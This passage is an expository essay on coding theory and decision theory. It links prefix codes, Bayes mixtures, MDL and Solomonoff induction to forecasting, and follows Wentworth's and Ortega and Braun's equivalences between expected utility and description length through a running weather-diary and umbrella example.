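To prove it, we can toss a fair coin repeatedly, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails. The tosses begin with a given codeword of L bits with probability 2^(−L). They can't begin with two different codewords, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer, which the code doesn't allow. So the probabilities of the codewords add up to at most 1. For sun, cloud and rain, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

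Conversely, any lengths that satisfy the inequality belong to some prefix code. To construct one, we go through the lengths from shortest to longest and assign each length L the next free stretch of the line from 0 to 1, making the stretch 2^(−L) long. The earlier stretches are all whole multiples of this length, so every number in the new stretch begins with the same L binary digits, which we use as the codeword. The inequality guarantees that the stretches fit, and because they don't overlap, no codeword is the beginning of another.

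A prefix code therefore defines a probability for each item, q(x) = 2^(−L(x)). If these add up to less than 1, the diarist could shorten a codeword without lengthening any other, so an efficient code's probabilities add up to exactly 1. Conversely, anyone with a probability distribution can build a code whose lengths are −log₂ q(x), rounded up to a whole number of bits.

The Kraft inequality resembles the Dutch book theorem. Ticket prices that add up to more than 1 expose the agent to a sure loss, and code lengths too short to satisfy the Kraft inequality leave the reader unable to decode the message. But the Dutch book argument needs assumptions about how the agent values bets, while the Kraft inequality follows from counting strings of bits.

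The probabilities need not be beliefs. One simple code for whole numbers of any size uses about 2 log₂ k + 1 bits for the number k. Someone who picks it for convenience is treating k as if it had probability of about 1/(2k²), perhaps without having thought about how likely each number is. Grünwald stresses in his tutorial that using a code does not commit anyone to the view that the data come from the corresponding distribution, or from any distribution.

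### Matching the code to the weather

If the data do come from a distribution p, the code with the shortest average length is the one built for p. For any code with probabilities q, the natural logarithm satisfies ln z ≤ z − 1, so

Σ p(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)) ≤ Σ p(x) (q(x)/p(x) − 1) = Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) ≤ 0.

Changing the sign and the base of the logarithm shows why the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. *Minimax redundancy for Markov chains with large state space* (2018) uses the same fact for codes with whole-number lengths, whose average length exceeds the entropy by at least this divergence. If the days are independent, the law of large numbers implies that the code with the shorter average length will almost certainly produce the shorter diary, provided the diary is long enough.

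A code for whole diaries also contains a forecast for each day. Suppose it gives probability 0.4 to rain on the first day and 0.2 to rain on both of the first two. Recording the first rainy day takes 1.32 bits and recording both takes 2.32, so the second adds 1 bit. One bit is the code length for a probability of 0.5, and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 is the probability of rain on the second day given rain on the first. Subtracting code lengths therefore conditions the probabilities, because it corresponds to dividing them. The length of the whole diary is the sum of the bits added each day. Each day adds minus log₂ of the probability that the diarist gave to that day's weather, a quantity statisticians call the log loss.

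Any forecasting rule fixed in advance gives each possible weather diary a probability, found by multiplying the probabilities the rule assigns to each day's recorded weather. The rule's forecasts are then conditional probabilities under that distribution. So even an odd rule, such as one that gives rain a 90 per cent chance after every dry day, updates by conditioning.

The diarist can object to such a rule only if they already have other probabilities. The umbrella agent originally assigned rain a probability of 12.5 per cent given a clear sky. If it planned to forecast 90 per cent after seeing a clear sky, it would expect, under its original probabilities, to use 2.38 more bits than necessary each clear morning. This argument compares plans using the agent's present probabilities, as does the argument that planning to condition maximises expected utility. It requires no bookmaker, but it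 replaces the agent's utilities with log loss.

### A mixture of possible climates

A diarist new to a town may not know how often it rains there. They could consider a family of models, each with a fixed daily chance of rain, but *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains that a family does not determine a code, because the Kraft inequality applies to one distribution at a time. They also cannot build a code that always does as well as the rate that fits best in hindsight. For a two-day diary, the rate that best fits each sequence gives it probability 1 if both days are dry or both are rainy, and 1/4 if it is "rain, dry" or "dry, rain". These four probabilities add up to 2.5, but the Kraft inequality allows a total of at most 1.

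The number of bits by which a code exceeds the best model in hindsight is its regret. One way to limit it is to use a Bayes mixture, a weighted average of the models' probabilities. If model i gives the diary x probability pᵢ(x) and has weight wᵢ, the mixture gives it

q(x) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(x).

This sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so

−log₂ q(x) ≤ −log₂ pᵢ(x) − log₂ wᵢ.

The mixture's code is at most −log₂ wᵢ bits longer than model i's. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, emphasises that this bound holds for every data sequence and doesn't depend on the sequence's length. The data need not come from any of the models.

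Suppose the diarist gives equal weight to eleven rates, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The mixture's regret relative to the best of those rates is then at most log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits, however many days the diary covers. If it rains on 3 of the first 10 days, the rate of 0.3 gives a code length of 8.81 bits and the mixture gives 10.50, a regret of 1.69 bits.

The mixture makes the same forecasts as Bayesian updating. Its probability of rain tomorrow is an average of the models' forecasts, each weighted by wᵢpᵢ(x), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. After these ten days, the weight on rate 0.3 has risen from 0.09 to 0.29, and the weights on rates 0 and 1 have fallen to zero. The original weights work as a prior, and the new ones work as the probabilities the diarist would get by conditioning on the record.

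The diarist could also mix all the rates from 0 to 1 uniformly, replacing the sum with an integral. This makes every number of rainy days from 0 to 10 equally likely, with probability 1/11. There are 120 ways to place three rainy days among ten, so this diary has probability 1/1,320 and takes 10.37 bits. After k rainy days in n, the uniform mixture gives the next day a (k + 1)/(n + 2) chance of rain, which is 1/3 for this diary.

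The bound of −log₂ wᵢ no longer applies, since any single rate now has weight zero. But the uniform mixture's regret can't exceed log₂(n + 1) bits, because the mixture gives each number of rainy days probability 1/(n + 1), and even a perfectly fitted rate can't give the observed number a probability above 1. Over 1,000 days the limit is under 10 bits, which is small compared with the hundreds of bits that the diary will usually take.

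### When the best code is a mixture

If the diary comes from one of a finite list of models, then for any code that isn't a mixture of those models, some mixture gives a shorter record on average, whichever model is the true one. Suppose the diarist is sure that the chance of rain is either 0.3 or 0.6, but uses a code built for 0.8. Mixtures of the two models give probabilities from 0.3 to 0.6, so the code for 0.8 isn't a mixture. A code built for 0.6 would shorten the average record in both cases. Like Wald's theorem on dominated choices, this result leaves many mixtures to choose from.

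The redundancy of a code is the average number of extra bits it uses when the data come from a given source. A cautious diarist might choose the code whose largest redundancy, over all sources in the class, is as small as possible. *Coding on countably infinite alphabets* (Boucheron, Garivier and Gassiat, 2008) states a theorem, drawing on work by Robert Gallager and others, that a mixture achieves this minimum for a record of fixed length with finitely or countably many possible symbols. The mixture's weights are the least favourable prior, which makes the average redundancy as large as possible even for a diarist who knows the prior.

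The argument treats coding as a game between the diarist and nature. If nature draws a source from a known prior, the distribution of the diary is a mixture, and the diarist's best code is the one built for that mixture. A code's worst-case redundancy is at least as large as its average redundancy under any prior, so it is at least the lowest average redundancy achievable under the least favourable prior. A minimax theorem shows that the code built for the mixture with that prior has a worst-case redundancy no larger than this bound.

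The average redundancy of a mixture also equals the average number of bits of information that the diary provides about its source. The maximum of this average is the capacity of an imaginary communication channel with the source as input and the diary as output, so the result is called the redundancy–capacity theorem.

The theorem identifies a usable code only if the smallest worst case is finite. Suppose there is one source for every whole number, and each source only repeats its own number. Any code must give some numbers arbitrarily long codewords, so the worst case is infinite. Boucheron and colleagues rule out classes like this with a compactness condition, which requires that finitely many small neighbourhoods can cover the whole class. If the only outcomes are rain and dry weather, and the rate of rain can be anything from 0 to 1, the worst case is finite and a least favourable prior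 exists.

That prior may look nothing like a reasonable belief about the weather. For a one-day diary, it puts half its weight on a town where it always rains and half on one where it never does, and the worst case is 1 bit. For two days, it puts weight 15/34 on each of these towns and 2/17 on a town where it rains half the time, and the worst case is 1.09 bits. With the one-day prior, a two-day diary of "rain, dry" would have probability zero and no codeword. So the theorem gives a Bayesian code for each diary length, but the prior can change with the length.

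The code with the smallest worst case is also close to the best possible for most sources in the class. As *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) explains, this follows from a stronger version of the theorem, proved by Neri Merhav and Meir Feder. But "most" is measured by the least favourable prior, so someone with good reason to expect a dry climate can still do better with a prior of their own.

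### Where the best code is not one prior

Redundancy is an average that assumes the data come from one of the sources. A diarist who doubts this might want the code with the smallest regret on the worst possible diary. Yuri Shtarkov found this code, called normalised maximum likelihood (NML), in 1987. It gives each diary its probability under the rate that fits it best, divided by the sum of these best-fit probabilities over all possible diaries.

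For two days, this means dividing 1, 1, 1/4 and 1/4 by their sum, 2.5. Two dry days and two rainy days each get probability 0.4, and the other two diaries get 0.1 each. The regret is log₂ 2.5, or about 1.32 bits, on every diary. No other code has a smaller worst-case regret, because any other code gives at least one diary a lower probability than NML does, which makes its regret on that diary higher.

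For three days, the corresponding sum is 26/9. NML gives three dry days probability 9/26, or 0.346, and two dry days followed by rain 0.051. The first two days are therefore dry with probability 0.397, compared with 0.400 in the code built for two days. A mixture of fixed rates would give the same probability in both cases, because the probability it assigns to two dry days does not depend on whether the diarist records a third.

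The difference is small but affects what the diarist should forecast. After one dry day, the two-day code gives rain on the second day a probability of 0.2, and the three-day code gives it 0.205. The diarist therefore has to know when the diary will end to forecast tomorrow's weather. *Scale-free Unconstrained Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2022) states that this strategy is optimal when the horizon, here the length of the diary, is known in advance. For a known horizon, the forecasts come from conditioning on a single distribution over diaries, but no single prior, updated indefinitely, gives the forecasts for all horizons.

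The table compares NML with three other codes for a ten-day diary. Jeffreys' prior gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. The two-part code first specifies one of the eleven rates and then encodes the diary with the code for that rate.

| Extra bits compared with the best fixed rate | No rainy days | 3 rainy days | 5 rainy days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part code | 3.46 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
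| Uniform mixture | 3.46 | 1.55 | 1.44 |
| Mixture with Jeffreys' prior | 2.50 | 2.03 | 2.02 |
| NML | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.22 |

The uniform mixture does better than NML on the diary with three rainy days, but worse when there is no rain. Jeffreys' prior comes close to NML throughout. For long diaries, its regret matches the smallest possible worst-case regret, about ½ log₂ n + 0.33 bits, except when the share of rainy days is close to 0 or 1. For a diary with no rain, its regret is about half a bit higher than this, however long the diary is. *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (2024) establishes bounds for mixtures that reach the smallest worst-case regret in the limit, both for exponential families (a large group of standard models that includes this one) and for several less regular models.

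Exact agreement is rare. *Horizon-Independent Optimal Prediction with Log-Loss in Exponential Families* (2013) uses a version of regret conditional on the first few observations. It shows that essentially only three exponential families have a best strategy that does not depend on the horizon. In those families, the best strategy is the mixture with Jeffreys' prior.

Sometimes NML doesn't exist even though some code does well on average. Boucheron and colleagues describe a class in which source k outputs the number k with some small probability and otherwise outputs 0. Suppose that probability is 1/(k + 1). The best-fitting probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity, so we can't rescale them to add up to 1, and every code has unlimited regret. But a code that uses 1 bit for 0 and 2 log₂ k + 2 bits for k averages at most 2.05 bits per number, whichever source produces the data.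 So a Bayesian code can guarantee a small average length even when no code can guarantee a small regret on every record.

### Choosing a single model

The two-part code in the table is the oldest form of the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which picks the model that gives the shortest total code length for model and data. By the Kraft inequality, the code lengths of the models define a prior over them. Minimising the total then means picking the most probable model given the data (*Description Length*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*).

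A Bayesian agent would keep all the models and average their forecasts. After 3 rainy days in 10, the two-part code uses the rate of 0.3 for its next forecast, while the mixture of the same eleven rates gives 0.333. The two-part code also takes 12.27 bits, compared with 10.50 for the mixture. The two-part code is longer because it has a separate codeword for the same diary under each of the eleven rates, though two would be infinitely long, and the diarist uses only the shortest and wastes the rest. The mixture adds the probabilities of all these codewords together, so it is never longer than the two-part code with the same prior.

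The model determines the code for the data, but the diarist has to choose the code for the models, and choosing it after seeing the data would let them cheat. They could give a one-bit codeword to a model that predicts exactly the weather they observed, and no other model would give a shorter total description. Grünwald's tutorial therefore requires a code for models that doesn't vary with the amount of data. For many classes of models, any such code will lead the diarist to the true model given enough data, as long as the true model has a codeword. But with a realistic amount of data, different codes can select different models, and this guarantee doesn't help the diarist choose between them.

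Some codes for models are also needlessly precise, such as the one that uses about 7 bits to choose among 101 rates for a 100-day diary. Over n days, rates closer together than about 1/√n fit the data almost equally well, so a list of rates spaced about that far apart needs roughly half as many bits.

Later versions of MDL avoid specifying a rate and compare classes of models by their NML code lengths. For three rainy days in ten, the class of all fixed rates takes 8.81 + 2.22 = 11.03 bits and the fair coin takes 10, so the fair coin still gives the shorter code. For 30 rainy days in 100, the class of fixed rates takes about 92 bits and the fair coin takes 100.

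The extra 2.22 bits measure how many different patterns the class can fit. They are the base-2 logarithm of 4.66, which is the sum, over all possible ten-day diaries, of the probability each diary gets from the model that fits it best. For a finite list of models, this sum equals the number of models minus the sum of each model's probability of being mistaken for another. So, loosely, ten days of weather can distinguish between four or five rates.

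The tutorial presents MDL's preference for simple models as a strategy, not a claim that the world is simple. The strategy can be useful even when the source of the data is complicated or no true distribution exists. Shalizi, in *The Minimum Description Length Principle (MDL)*, finds the idea appealing but isn't fully convinced. He has doubts about the choice of a code for models, and about whether MDL does much better in practice than other ways of penalising complicated models, or sometimes even than choosing the best-fitting model.

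### Solomonoff's mixture over programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every pattern a computer could produce. Imagine feeding a universal computer a program chosen by tossing a fair coin for each bit. *Algorithmic Information Theory* defines the probability of a sequence x as the chance that the computer's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the shortest inputs p that make the output begin with x.

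Each extra bit halves a program's probability, so sequences with short programs get high probabilities. The forecast for rain the next day is the share of the observed sequence's probability that comes from programs that print "rain" next. Since some programs run forever without printing anything more, the forecasts for rain and dry weather can add up to less than 1.

The link to description length is close. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* states a theorem for a version of this probability that counts only programs that print x and then stop. The complexity of x, K(x), equals minus log₂ of that probability, up to a constant. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also gives a general form of two-part coding. For any distribution P that a computer can calculate,

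K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K(P) + a constant.

We can describe the data by giving a program for P and then encoding the data with the code built for P. The length of the shortest such program, K(P), plays the same role as −log₂ wᵢ in a mixture. Solomonoff's prior is a Bayes mixture, so on every sequence its regret against any computable model is at most a constant. If the data come from a computable distribution, the prior's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

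The constant depends on the computer. Suppose we modify an ordinary universal computer so that if the first bit of a program is 1, it prints ten dry days followed by endless rain, and if the first bit is 0, it treats the rest of the input as the original computer would. The modified computer is still universal, because it can run every program that the original can, with one extra bit at the start. But it assigns at least half its probability to ten dry days followed by endless rain. After ten dry days, it therefore puts the chance of rain the next day at 50 per cent or more, whereas a more natural computer would probably assign a higher probability to another dry day than to rain.

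Changing the computer has a limited effect if both computers are fixed before the data arrive. Over any diary, however long, the modified computer's total log loss exceeds the original's by at most one bit. A dry eleventh day rules out the strange program, and on data from a computable source the two computers' forecasts eventually converge. But someone who already has ten days of data can always design a universal computer that makes almost any forecast they like for the eleventh. Sterkenburg notes that, for a given sequence, the ratio between the probabilities from two such priors "can be literally anything".

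Sterkenburg argues that choosing the computer is an inductive assumption, just like choosing any other prior. He relies on a theorem that the priors obtained from different universal computers are exactly the mixtures obtained from different computable weights on the models. These models include every computable distribution and some that a computer can only approximate. Asking which computer is right is thus the same as asking which weights are right. The theorem also holds if the program's bits come from any of many other random processes instead of a fair coin, so the link between probability and program length is only one way of describing the prior. The forecasts converge because every model has some weight, and he doubts that the preference for short programs adds anything to this explanation.

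Duersch and Catanach (2021), in *Parsimonious Inference*, try to reduce the arbitrariness by considering several computers at once. They give less weight to those that are hard for the others to simulate, and show that consistency determines a unique set of weights. They acknowledge that the choice of which computers to compare is still subjective.

The prior is also impossible to compute, and so is any forecasting rule with the same guarantee. The proof follows an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a computer program could produce the forecasts. Each day, we could run it and choose weather to which it gave a probability of at most 50 per cent. This procedure is computable, so another program can predict the resulting sequence perfectly, with no log loss. The first program loses at least one bit every day, so its regret relative to the other program grows without limit, which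 breaks the guarantee.

In practice one would have to use a computable approximation. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this undermines the defence from convergence, because priors from different computers converge on the same forecasts but computable approximations to them don't always. Sterkenburg adds that any computable forecasting rule counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's prior for some universal computer and some limits on its running time. So the advice to approximate the prior hardly narrows down which rule to use. Even the uncomputable version assumes that the data come from something a computer could simulate, which may not be true of nature.

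### Forecasts with nothing at stake

All these results judge a forecast by its log loss, which need not reflect how much a mistake harms the person relying on the forecast. The umbrella agent takes its umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 0.2. If the true chance is 0.3, a code built for 0.9 wastes 1.49 bits a day, but the agent takes the umbrella on either forecast. If the true chance is 0.21, a code built for 0.19 wastes only 0.002 bits a day, but an agent that relies on the 0.19 forecast leaves the umbrella at home when it should take it.

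The codes contain no utilities from which to work out such losses. Two diarists with the same probabilities should use the same code, even if one loves rain and the other hates it. A diarist also doesn't choose actions that affect the weather, so the derivation gives a Bayesian forecaster with no goals. When Hutter turned Solomonoff's predictor into an agent called AIXI in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he had to add rewards and a rule for maximising them, both from decision theory.

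## How can maximising expected utility be rewritten as shortening a description?

Unlike the weather diarist, an agent that acts can change the outcomes being recorded. In 2021 Wentworth showed that an agent that maximises expected utility also minimises the average number of bits needed to record the outcome, provided the code gives shorter codewords to outcomes the agent prefers.

He illustrates this with a building site. Suppose a code gives short codewords to worlds with a house on the site and long ones to worlds with piles of timber. A builder who turns the timber into a house shortens the description of the site. If someone moves the timber ten feet to the left before work starts, the builder still produces a house, and the description is still short.

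### From utilities to codewords

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and u(x) is the utility of outcome x. To build the code, we choose any positive number a and define the goal distribution q:

q(x) = 2^(a·u(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^(a·u(x)).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal code for q then has lengths

−log₂ q(x) = log₂ Z − a·u(x),

so each extra unit of utility shortens the codeword by a bits. If an act leads to outcome x with probability p(x), the average code length is

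Σ p(x) · (−log₂ q(x)) = log₂ Z − a · (expected utility of the act).

Since log₂ Z is the same for every act, the act with the highest expected utility has the shortest average code length. With a = 1, the umbrella agent's code looks like this:

| Outcome | Utility | Goal probability | Code length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0 | 0.211 | 2.245 |
| Dry with umbrella | 0.8 | 0.367 | 1.445 |
| Dry and unburdened | 1 | 0.422 | 1.245 |

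The description is always 1.445 bits long if the agent takes the umbrella, and averages 0.3 × 2.245 + 0.7 × 1.245 = 1.545 bits if the agent leaves it. The agent therefore takes the umbrella. The difference of 0.1 bits equals the difference between the expected utilities, which are 0.8 for taking the umbrella and 0.7 for leaving it.

Conversely, given any code with a finite codeword for every outcome, we can define an outcome's utility as minus its code length.

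The zero and unit of a utility scale are both arbitrary, but only the choice of zero has no effect on the code. If we add 5 to every utility, Z grows to match and the code stays the same. Doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling a, which changes the code. If a rises from 1 to 10, "wet" takes 10.32 bits and "dry and unburdened" takes 0.32. Leaving the umbrella then takes 1 bit more on average than taking it, up from 0.1 bits. The agent makes the same choice, but its goal distribution now gives getting wet a probability below 0.1 per cent, down from 21 per cent. The agent's preferences don't determine which of these distributions is right.

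### Matching the goal distribution is a different aim

Minimising the average code length can conflict with making the world resemble the goal distribution, even though that distribution looks like a picture of the world the agent wants. The average code length is the KL divergence of an act's outcomes from the goal distribution plus the entropy of those outcomes, and making the world resemble the goal distribution means minimising only the KL divergence.

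| | Take the umbrella | Leave it | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average code length | 1.445 | 1.545 | Take |
| Entropy of the outcomes | 0 | 0.881 | Take |
| KL divergence from the goal | 1.445 | 0.664 | Leave |

Leaving the umbrella gives a mixture of two outcomes, which is closer to the spread-out goal distribution than a single certain outcome is. An agent that minimised only the KL divergence would therefore leave the umbrella, even though doing so has lower expected utility.

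The conflict is even clearer if the agent can bring about any distribution it likes. It would minimise the KL divergence by reproducing the goal distribution exactly, which means getting wet on 21 per cent of mornings, but it would minimise the average code length by being dry and unburdened every morning. One reader of Wentworth's argument inferred from cases like this that the entropy alone determines the agent's choice. Wentworth replied that the KL divergence still determines which outcome the agent picks. Each of the three outcomes has zero entropy if it is certain, so they differ only in their KL divergences, which are 2.245, 1.445 and 1.245 bits.

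By the formula for code length, minimising the KL divergence is the same as maximising expected utility plus 1/a times the entropy. This entropy bonus shrinks as a grows. With a = 10, leaving the umbrella gets a bonus of 0.088, which is less than the 0.1 it loses in expected utility, so minimising the divergence and maximising expected utility both favour taking the umbrella.

Wentworth reconciles the two aims for any a by including more in the outcome. Suppose each outcome also records the weather, and the goal distribution splits each outcome's probability equally between rain and no rain. This adds one bit to every codeword. Taking the umbrella now leads to "dry with umbrella, rain" with probability 0.3 and "dry with umbrella, no rain" with probability 0.7, so its entropy is 0.881 bits, the same as for leaving it. Subtracting this from the new average lengths of 2.445 and 2.545 bits gives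 KL divergences of 1.564 bits for taking the umbrella and 1.664 bits for leaving it. The agent that minimises KL divergence now takes the umbrella too.

The method works here because the act doesn't affect the weather, and the act and the weather together determine the outcome. Savage's states have the same two properties. If a problem has no such states, one can add them. Wentworth gives the example of choosing between flipping a coin and rolling a die. He redescribes it so that both always happen and the agent chooses which result counts. Another reader worked out a version that adds a random component to the outcome. The agent doesn't care about this component, which has just enough entropy to make the total entropy the same for every act. Wentworth confirmed that this version was correct.

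Once the entropy is equal, we can describe the agent as bringing the world as close as possible to its goal distribution. This is a little artificial, because much of that distribution now concerns things the agent doesn't care about.

### What the equivalence assumes

The derivation starts with expected utility and rewrites it, so it gives no reason to average code lengths. A cautious agent could use the same code to minimise the longest codeword it might need, and would take the umbrella even when the chance of rain was one in a thousand. Another agent could minimise the code length it was most likely to need, and would leave the umbrella whenever rain was less likely than not. Someone shortening a long diary has a reason to care about the average, but someone deciding once whether to carry an umbrella does not. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived averaging from the independence axiom,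 and the equivalence provides no substitute for that axiom.

The agent's probabilities are also inputs. After seeing a clear sky, an agent that conditions puts the chance of rain at 0.125. Its average code length for leaving the umbrella is then 1.370 bits, so it leaves the umbrella. An agent that jumps to 0.9 after seeing the same sky gets 2.145 bits for leaving the umbrella, so it takes the umbrella. Both minimise average code length by their own current probabilities, so the equivalence gives no reason to prefer conditioning. It also doesn't settle how to work out the probabilities of an act's outcomes. Wentworth allows either conditioning on the act as evidence or modelling it as an intervention, and decision theorists disagree about which is right.

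Some readers thought this resembled Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, in which one can change an agent's probabilities and values together without changing its preferences. Another reader objected that the equivalence turns utilities into probabilities without involving the agent's beliefs. The umbrella agent's goal probability of 0.211 for getting wet is indeed not a forecast, and the agent still needs a separate belief that the chance of rain is 0.3. Wentworth added that neither distribution has to be inside the agent. An observer can use one to describe how the world changes and the other to describe where the world is heading.

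A short codeword also doesn't imply a simple outcome. One reader wanted a wall with as many pigeonholes as possible, and pointed out that a wall with holes takes longer to describe than a blank one. We can represent this preference with a code that gives blank walls even longer codewords. If the wall has room for ten holes and each hole adds one unit of utility, then with a = 1 we can give a wall with ten holes a codeword of about 1 bit and a blank wall one of about 11 bits. Kolmogorov complexity can't replace this code, because the length of the shortest program for an outcome doesn't measure how much anyone wants it.

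### Infinitely many outcomes

This method fails if the reader wants as many pigeonholes as possible and the wall can have any number of them. Each extra hole would have to shorten the wall's codeword. But if a blank wall has a 20-bit codeword, there are only finitely many shorter codewords to assign to infinitely many better walls. In the formula, Z is infinite, so we can't rescale the goal probabilities to add up to 1.

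A reader asked a similar question, noting that code lengths cannot fall below zero, while a utility such as pleasure minus pain has no upper limit. Wentworth suggested approaching the infinite case through finite ones. If the wall has room for N holes, k holes take about N + 1 − k bits. As N grows, every length grows without limit, but five holes always take 2 bits fewer than three. He proposed keeping only such differences. Information theorists do the same with continuous quantities, because recording a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits. The differences preserve the agent's preferences, but no code has infinitely long codewords that differ by 2 bits, so "2 bits shorter" here only means "2 units better".

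With infinitely many outcomes, Z is infinite even if the utilities are bounded. If they lie between 0 and 1, for example, each outcome adds at least 1 to Z. Savage's theorem requires bounded utilities, so an agent that satisfies his axioms and distinguishes infinitely many outcomes never has a goal distribution of this kind. Ortega and Braun's *A conversion between utility and information* states a theorem that turns desirabilities into log probabilities on any countable set, provided the desirabilities have an upper limit. The theorem also needs Z to be finite, because no probability distribution can represent every whole number being equally desirable.

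One remedy is to start with a base distribution m that covers all the outcomes, and make q(x) proportional to m(x) · 2^(a·u(x)). Z is then finite if the utilities have an upper limit. But the code lengths also depend on m, so an agent that minimised its average code length would favour outcomes that m makes probable, whether or not it wanted them. To maximise expected utility, it must instead maximise the average number of bits that the code for q saves over the code for m.

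### Whether bits measure the size of an achievement

Another reader doubted that the number of bits saved is closely related to how much the outcome matters to the agent. Suppose it takes 100 bits to specify the state of the world, and an agent dislikes a random quarter of the possible states. Specifying one of the states it likes still takes 99.58 bits, so satisfying the agent saves only 0.42 bits. Wentworth considered this an advantage. An agent with such a large target needs little optimisation to hit it, and since the unit of utility is arbitrary, we can't tell from utilities alone whether an improvement is large or small.

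The reader answered with an example of ten heavy rocks and a wall of 100 cubbyholes, ten by ten. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row and another in the top row. Both goals rule out the same number of arrangements, but the second takes more work. Wentworth replied that the energy used for lifting could have achieved something elsewhere, so a full account must include the rest of the world. The reader was not convinced, because a charged battery has few possible states and the heat its energy becomes has many. By this reasoning, someone can use energy to get what they want and leave the world harder to describe than before.

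The two of them were using different measures. In the code from the equivalence, moving from a disliked state to a liked one shortens the description by *a* bits, however many states there are of each kind, and *a* can be any positive number. The 0.42 bits is log₂(4/3), the KL divergence of a uniform distribution over the liked states from a uniform distribution over all states. It does not depend on *a*, but it requires an assumption about which states would be likely if the agent did nothing.

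### Deriving utility from probability

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, derive utilities from probabilities. They describe a system by the probabilities of everything it might do or observe, and interpret a more probable event as one the system finds more desirable. They require utilities to be real numbers, to rank events in the same order as the probabilities, and to add up, apart from a constant. For example, the utility of drinking coffee and eating a croissant must be the utility of the coffee plus that of the croissant given the coffee.

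These conditions force utility to be a logarithm of probability. If we set the constant to zero and write f(p) for the utility of an event with probability p, then n such events in a row have probability pⁿ and utility n · f(p). So f(1/8) must be three times f(1/2). For a probability of 0.3, we can use the fact that 0.3¹⁰ lies between 1/2¹⁷ and 1/2¹⁸. Ten times f(0.3) must then lie between 17 and 18 times f(1/2), so f(0.3) is between 1.7 and 1.8 times f(1/2). Higher powers narrow the range to a single value, log₂(1/0.3) = 1.737. In general,

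U = α log₂ P + β,

where α is positive and β is the constant. This is the relation between utilities and goal probabilities in Wentworth's equivalence, with α = 1/a.

Wentworth's goal distribution describes what an agent wants, even if the agent rarely gets it, whereas Ortega and Braun's distribution describes what the system does and what it expects to observe. Their theorem therefore derives desires from frequencies and forecasts. *A conversion between utility and information* shows that an agent's expected reward is minus the cross-entropy between what actually happens and the agent's own distribution. In one example, an agent learns to predict a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, after which heads brings it a higher reward than tails because heads is more probable. By the same rule, an accurate forecaster in a town where it rains nine days in ten would find rain more desirable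 than dry weather, though most people would say the forecaster expects rain rather than wishes for it.

Ortega and Braun also show that the distribution P maximises what they call free utility, which is expected utility plus α times the entropy. With α = 1, taking the umbrella has a free utility of 0.8 and leaving it has a free utility of 0.7 + 0.881 = 1.581. Maximising free utility therefore favours leaving the umbrella, as minimising KL divergence alone does. Their conditions on utility do not imply the averaging in free utility, because P also maximises other quantities, such as minus the squared distance from P.

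### An agent that pays for its decisions

To model a decision, Ortega and Braun add a target utility that doesn't come from the system's existing behaviour. The agent starts with habits, represented by a probability for each act, and pays α units of utility for each bit by which its new probabilities diverge from them. It maximises

expected utility − α · KL(new probabilities ‖ habits).

The best new probability of each act is proportional to its habitual probability multiplied by 2^(U/α), where U is the act's expected utility. Suppose the umbrella agent habitually takes its umbrella on half of all mornings, and α, the utility deducted per bit, is 0.1. The multipliers are 2⁸ for taking the umbrella and 2⁷ for leaving it, so the new probability of taking it is 2/3.

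| Probability of taking the umbrella | Expected utility | Cost of the bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, the habit | 0.750 | 0 | 0.750 |
| 2/3 | 0.767 | 0.008 | 0.759 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.700 |

With a penalty of 0.01 per bit, the agent would take the umbrella 99.9 per cent of the time. As the penalty approaches zero, the agent becomes an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, and as the penalty rises without limit, the agent goes on acting from habit. In their model of known environments, the penalty applies only to changes in the probabilities of the agent's own actions, so the agent receives no bonus for the randomness of the weather. That bonus misled the agent that minimised only the KL divergence from its goal.

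Ortega and colleagues justify the cost by describing a decision as a search. If a random draw hits the target with probability 1/8, the agent needs eight draws on average, and the decision has a cost proportional to log₂ 8, or 3 bits. They also describe a simple way to choose without computing these sums. The umbrella agent can toss a coin to propose an act. It always accepts "take", the better act, and accepts "leave" with probability 2^((0.7 − 0.8)/0.1) = 1/2. If it rejects a proposal, it tosses again. It takes the umbrella two times in three, after an average of 1.33 proposals. Even with a million options, the average number of proposals depends on the share of options that are good, not on the total number.

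Ortega and colleagues suppose that the agent tries to maximise utility and runs out of resources at a moment it can't predict. An observer can then describe its choice as a compromise between utility and the resources used, although the agent never weighed one against the other. They argue that an agent that calculated how much thinking is worthwhile would also have to decide how much effort to put into that calculation, and so on without end.

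Their formula for the value of a decision extends to chance events the agent distrusts. In one version of Ellsberg's problem, a box holds 50 black and 50 white balls, and another holds 100 black and white balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the known box whichever colour wins. Suppose winning has utility 1 and losing 0, and the agent gives black a probability of 1/2 in both boxes. It can value the known box at the average, 0.5, and the unknown one at −log₂(½ · 2⁰ + ½ · 2⁻¹) = 0.415, as if something were working against the agent. It then prefers the known box for either colour. An agent that maximises expected utility could not have both preferences, whatever probabilities it assigned. So the theory includes expected utility as a special case but also allows choices that violate it.

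### Active inference

Several readers told Wentworth that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had already written preferences as a probability distribution, as Wentworth had suspected. Friston's theory, active inference, treats perception and action as ways of reducing surprise, which is measured as the code length of an observation. Levine compares an active inference agent with a standard utility maximiser. Both model how the world changes and what they will observe in each hidden state, but they update their beliefs and choose actions differently.

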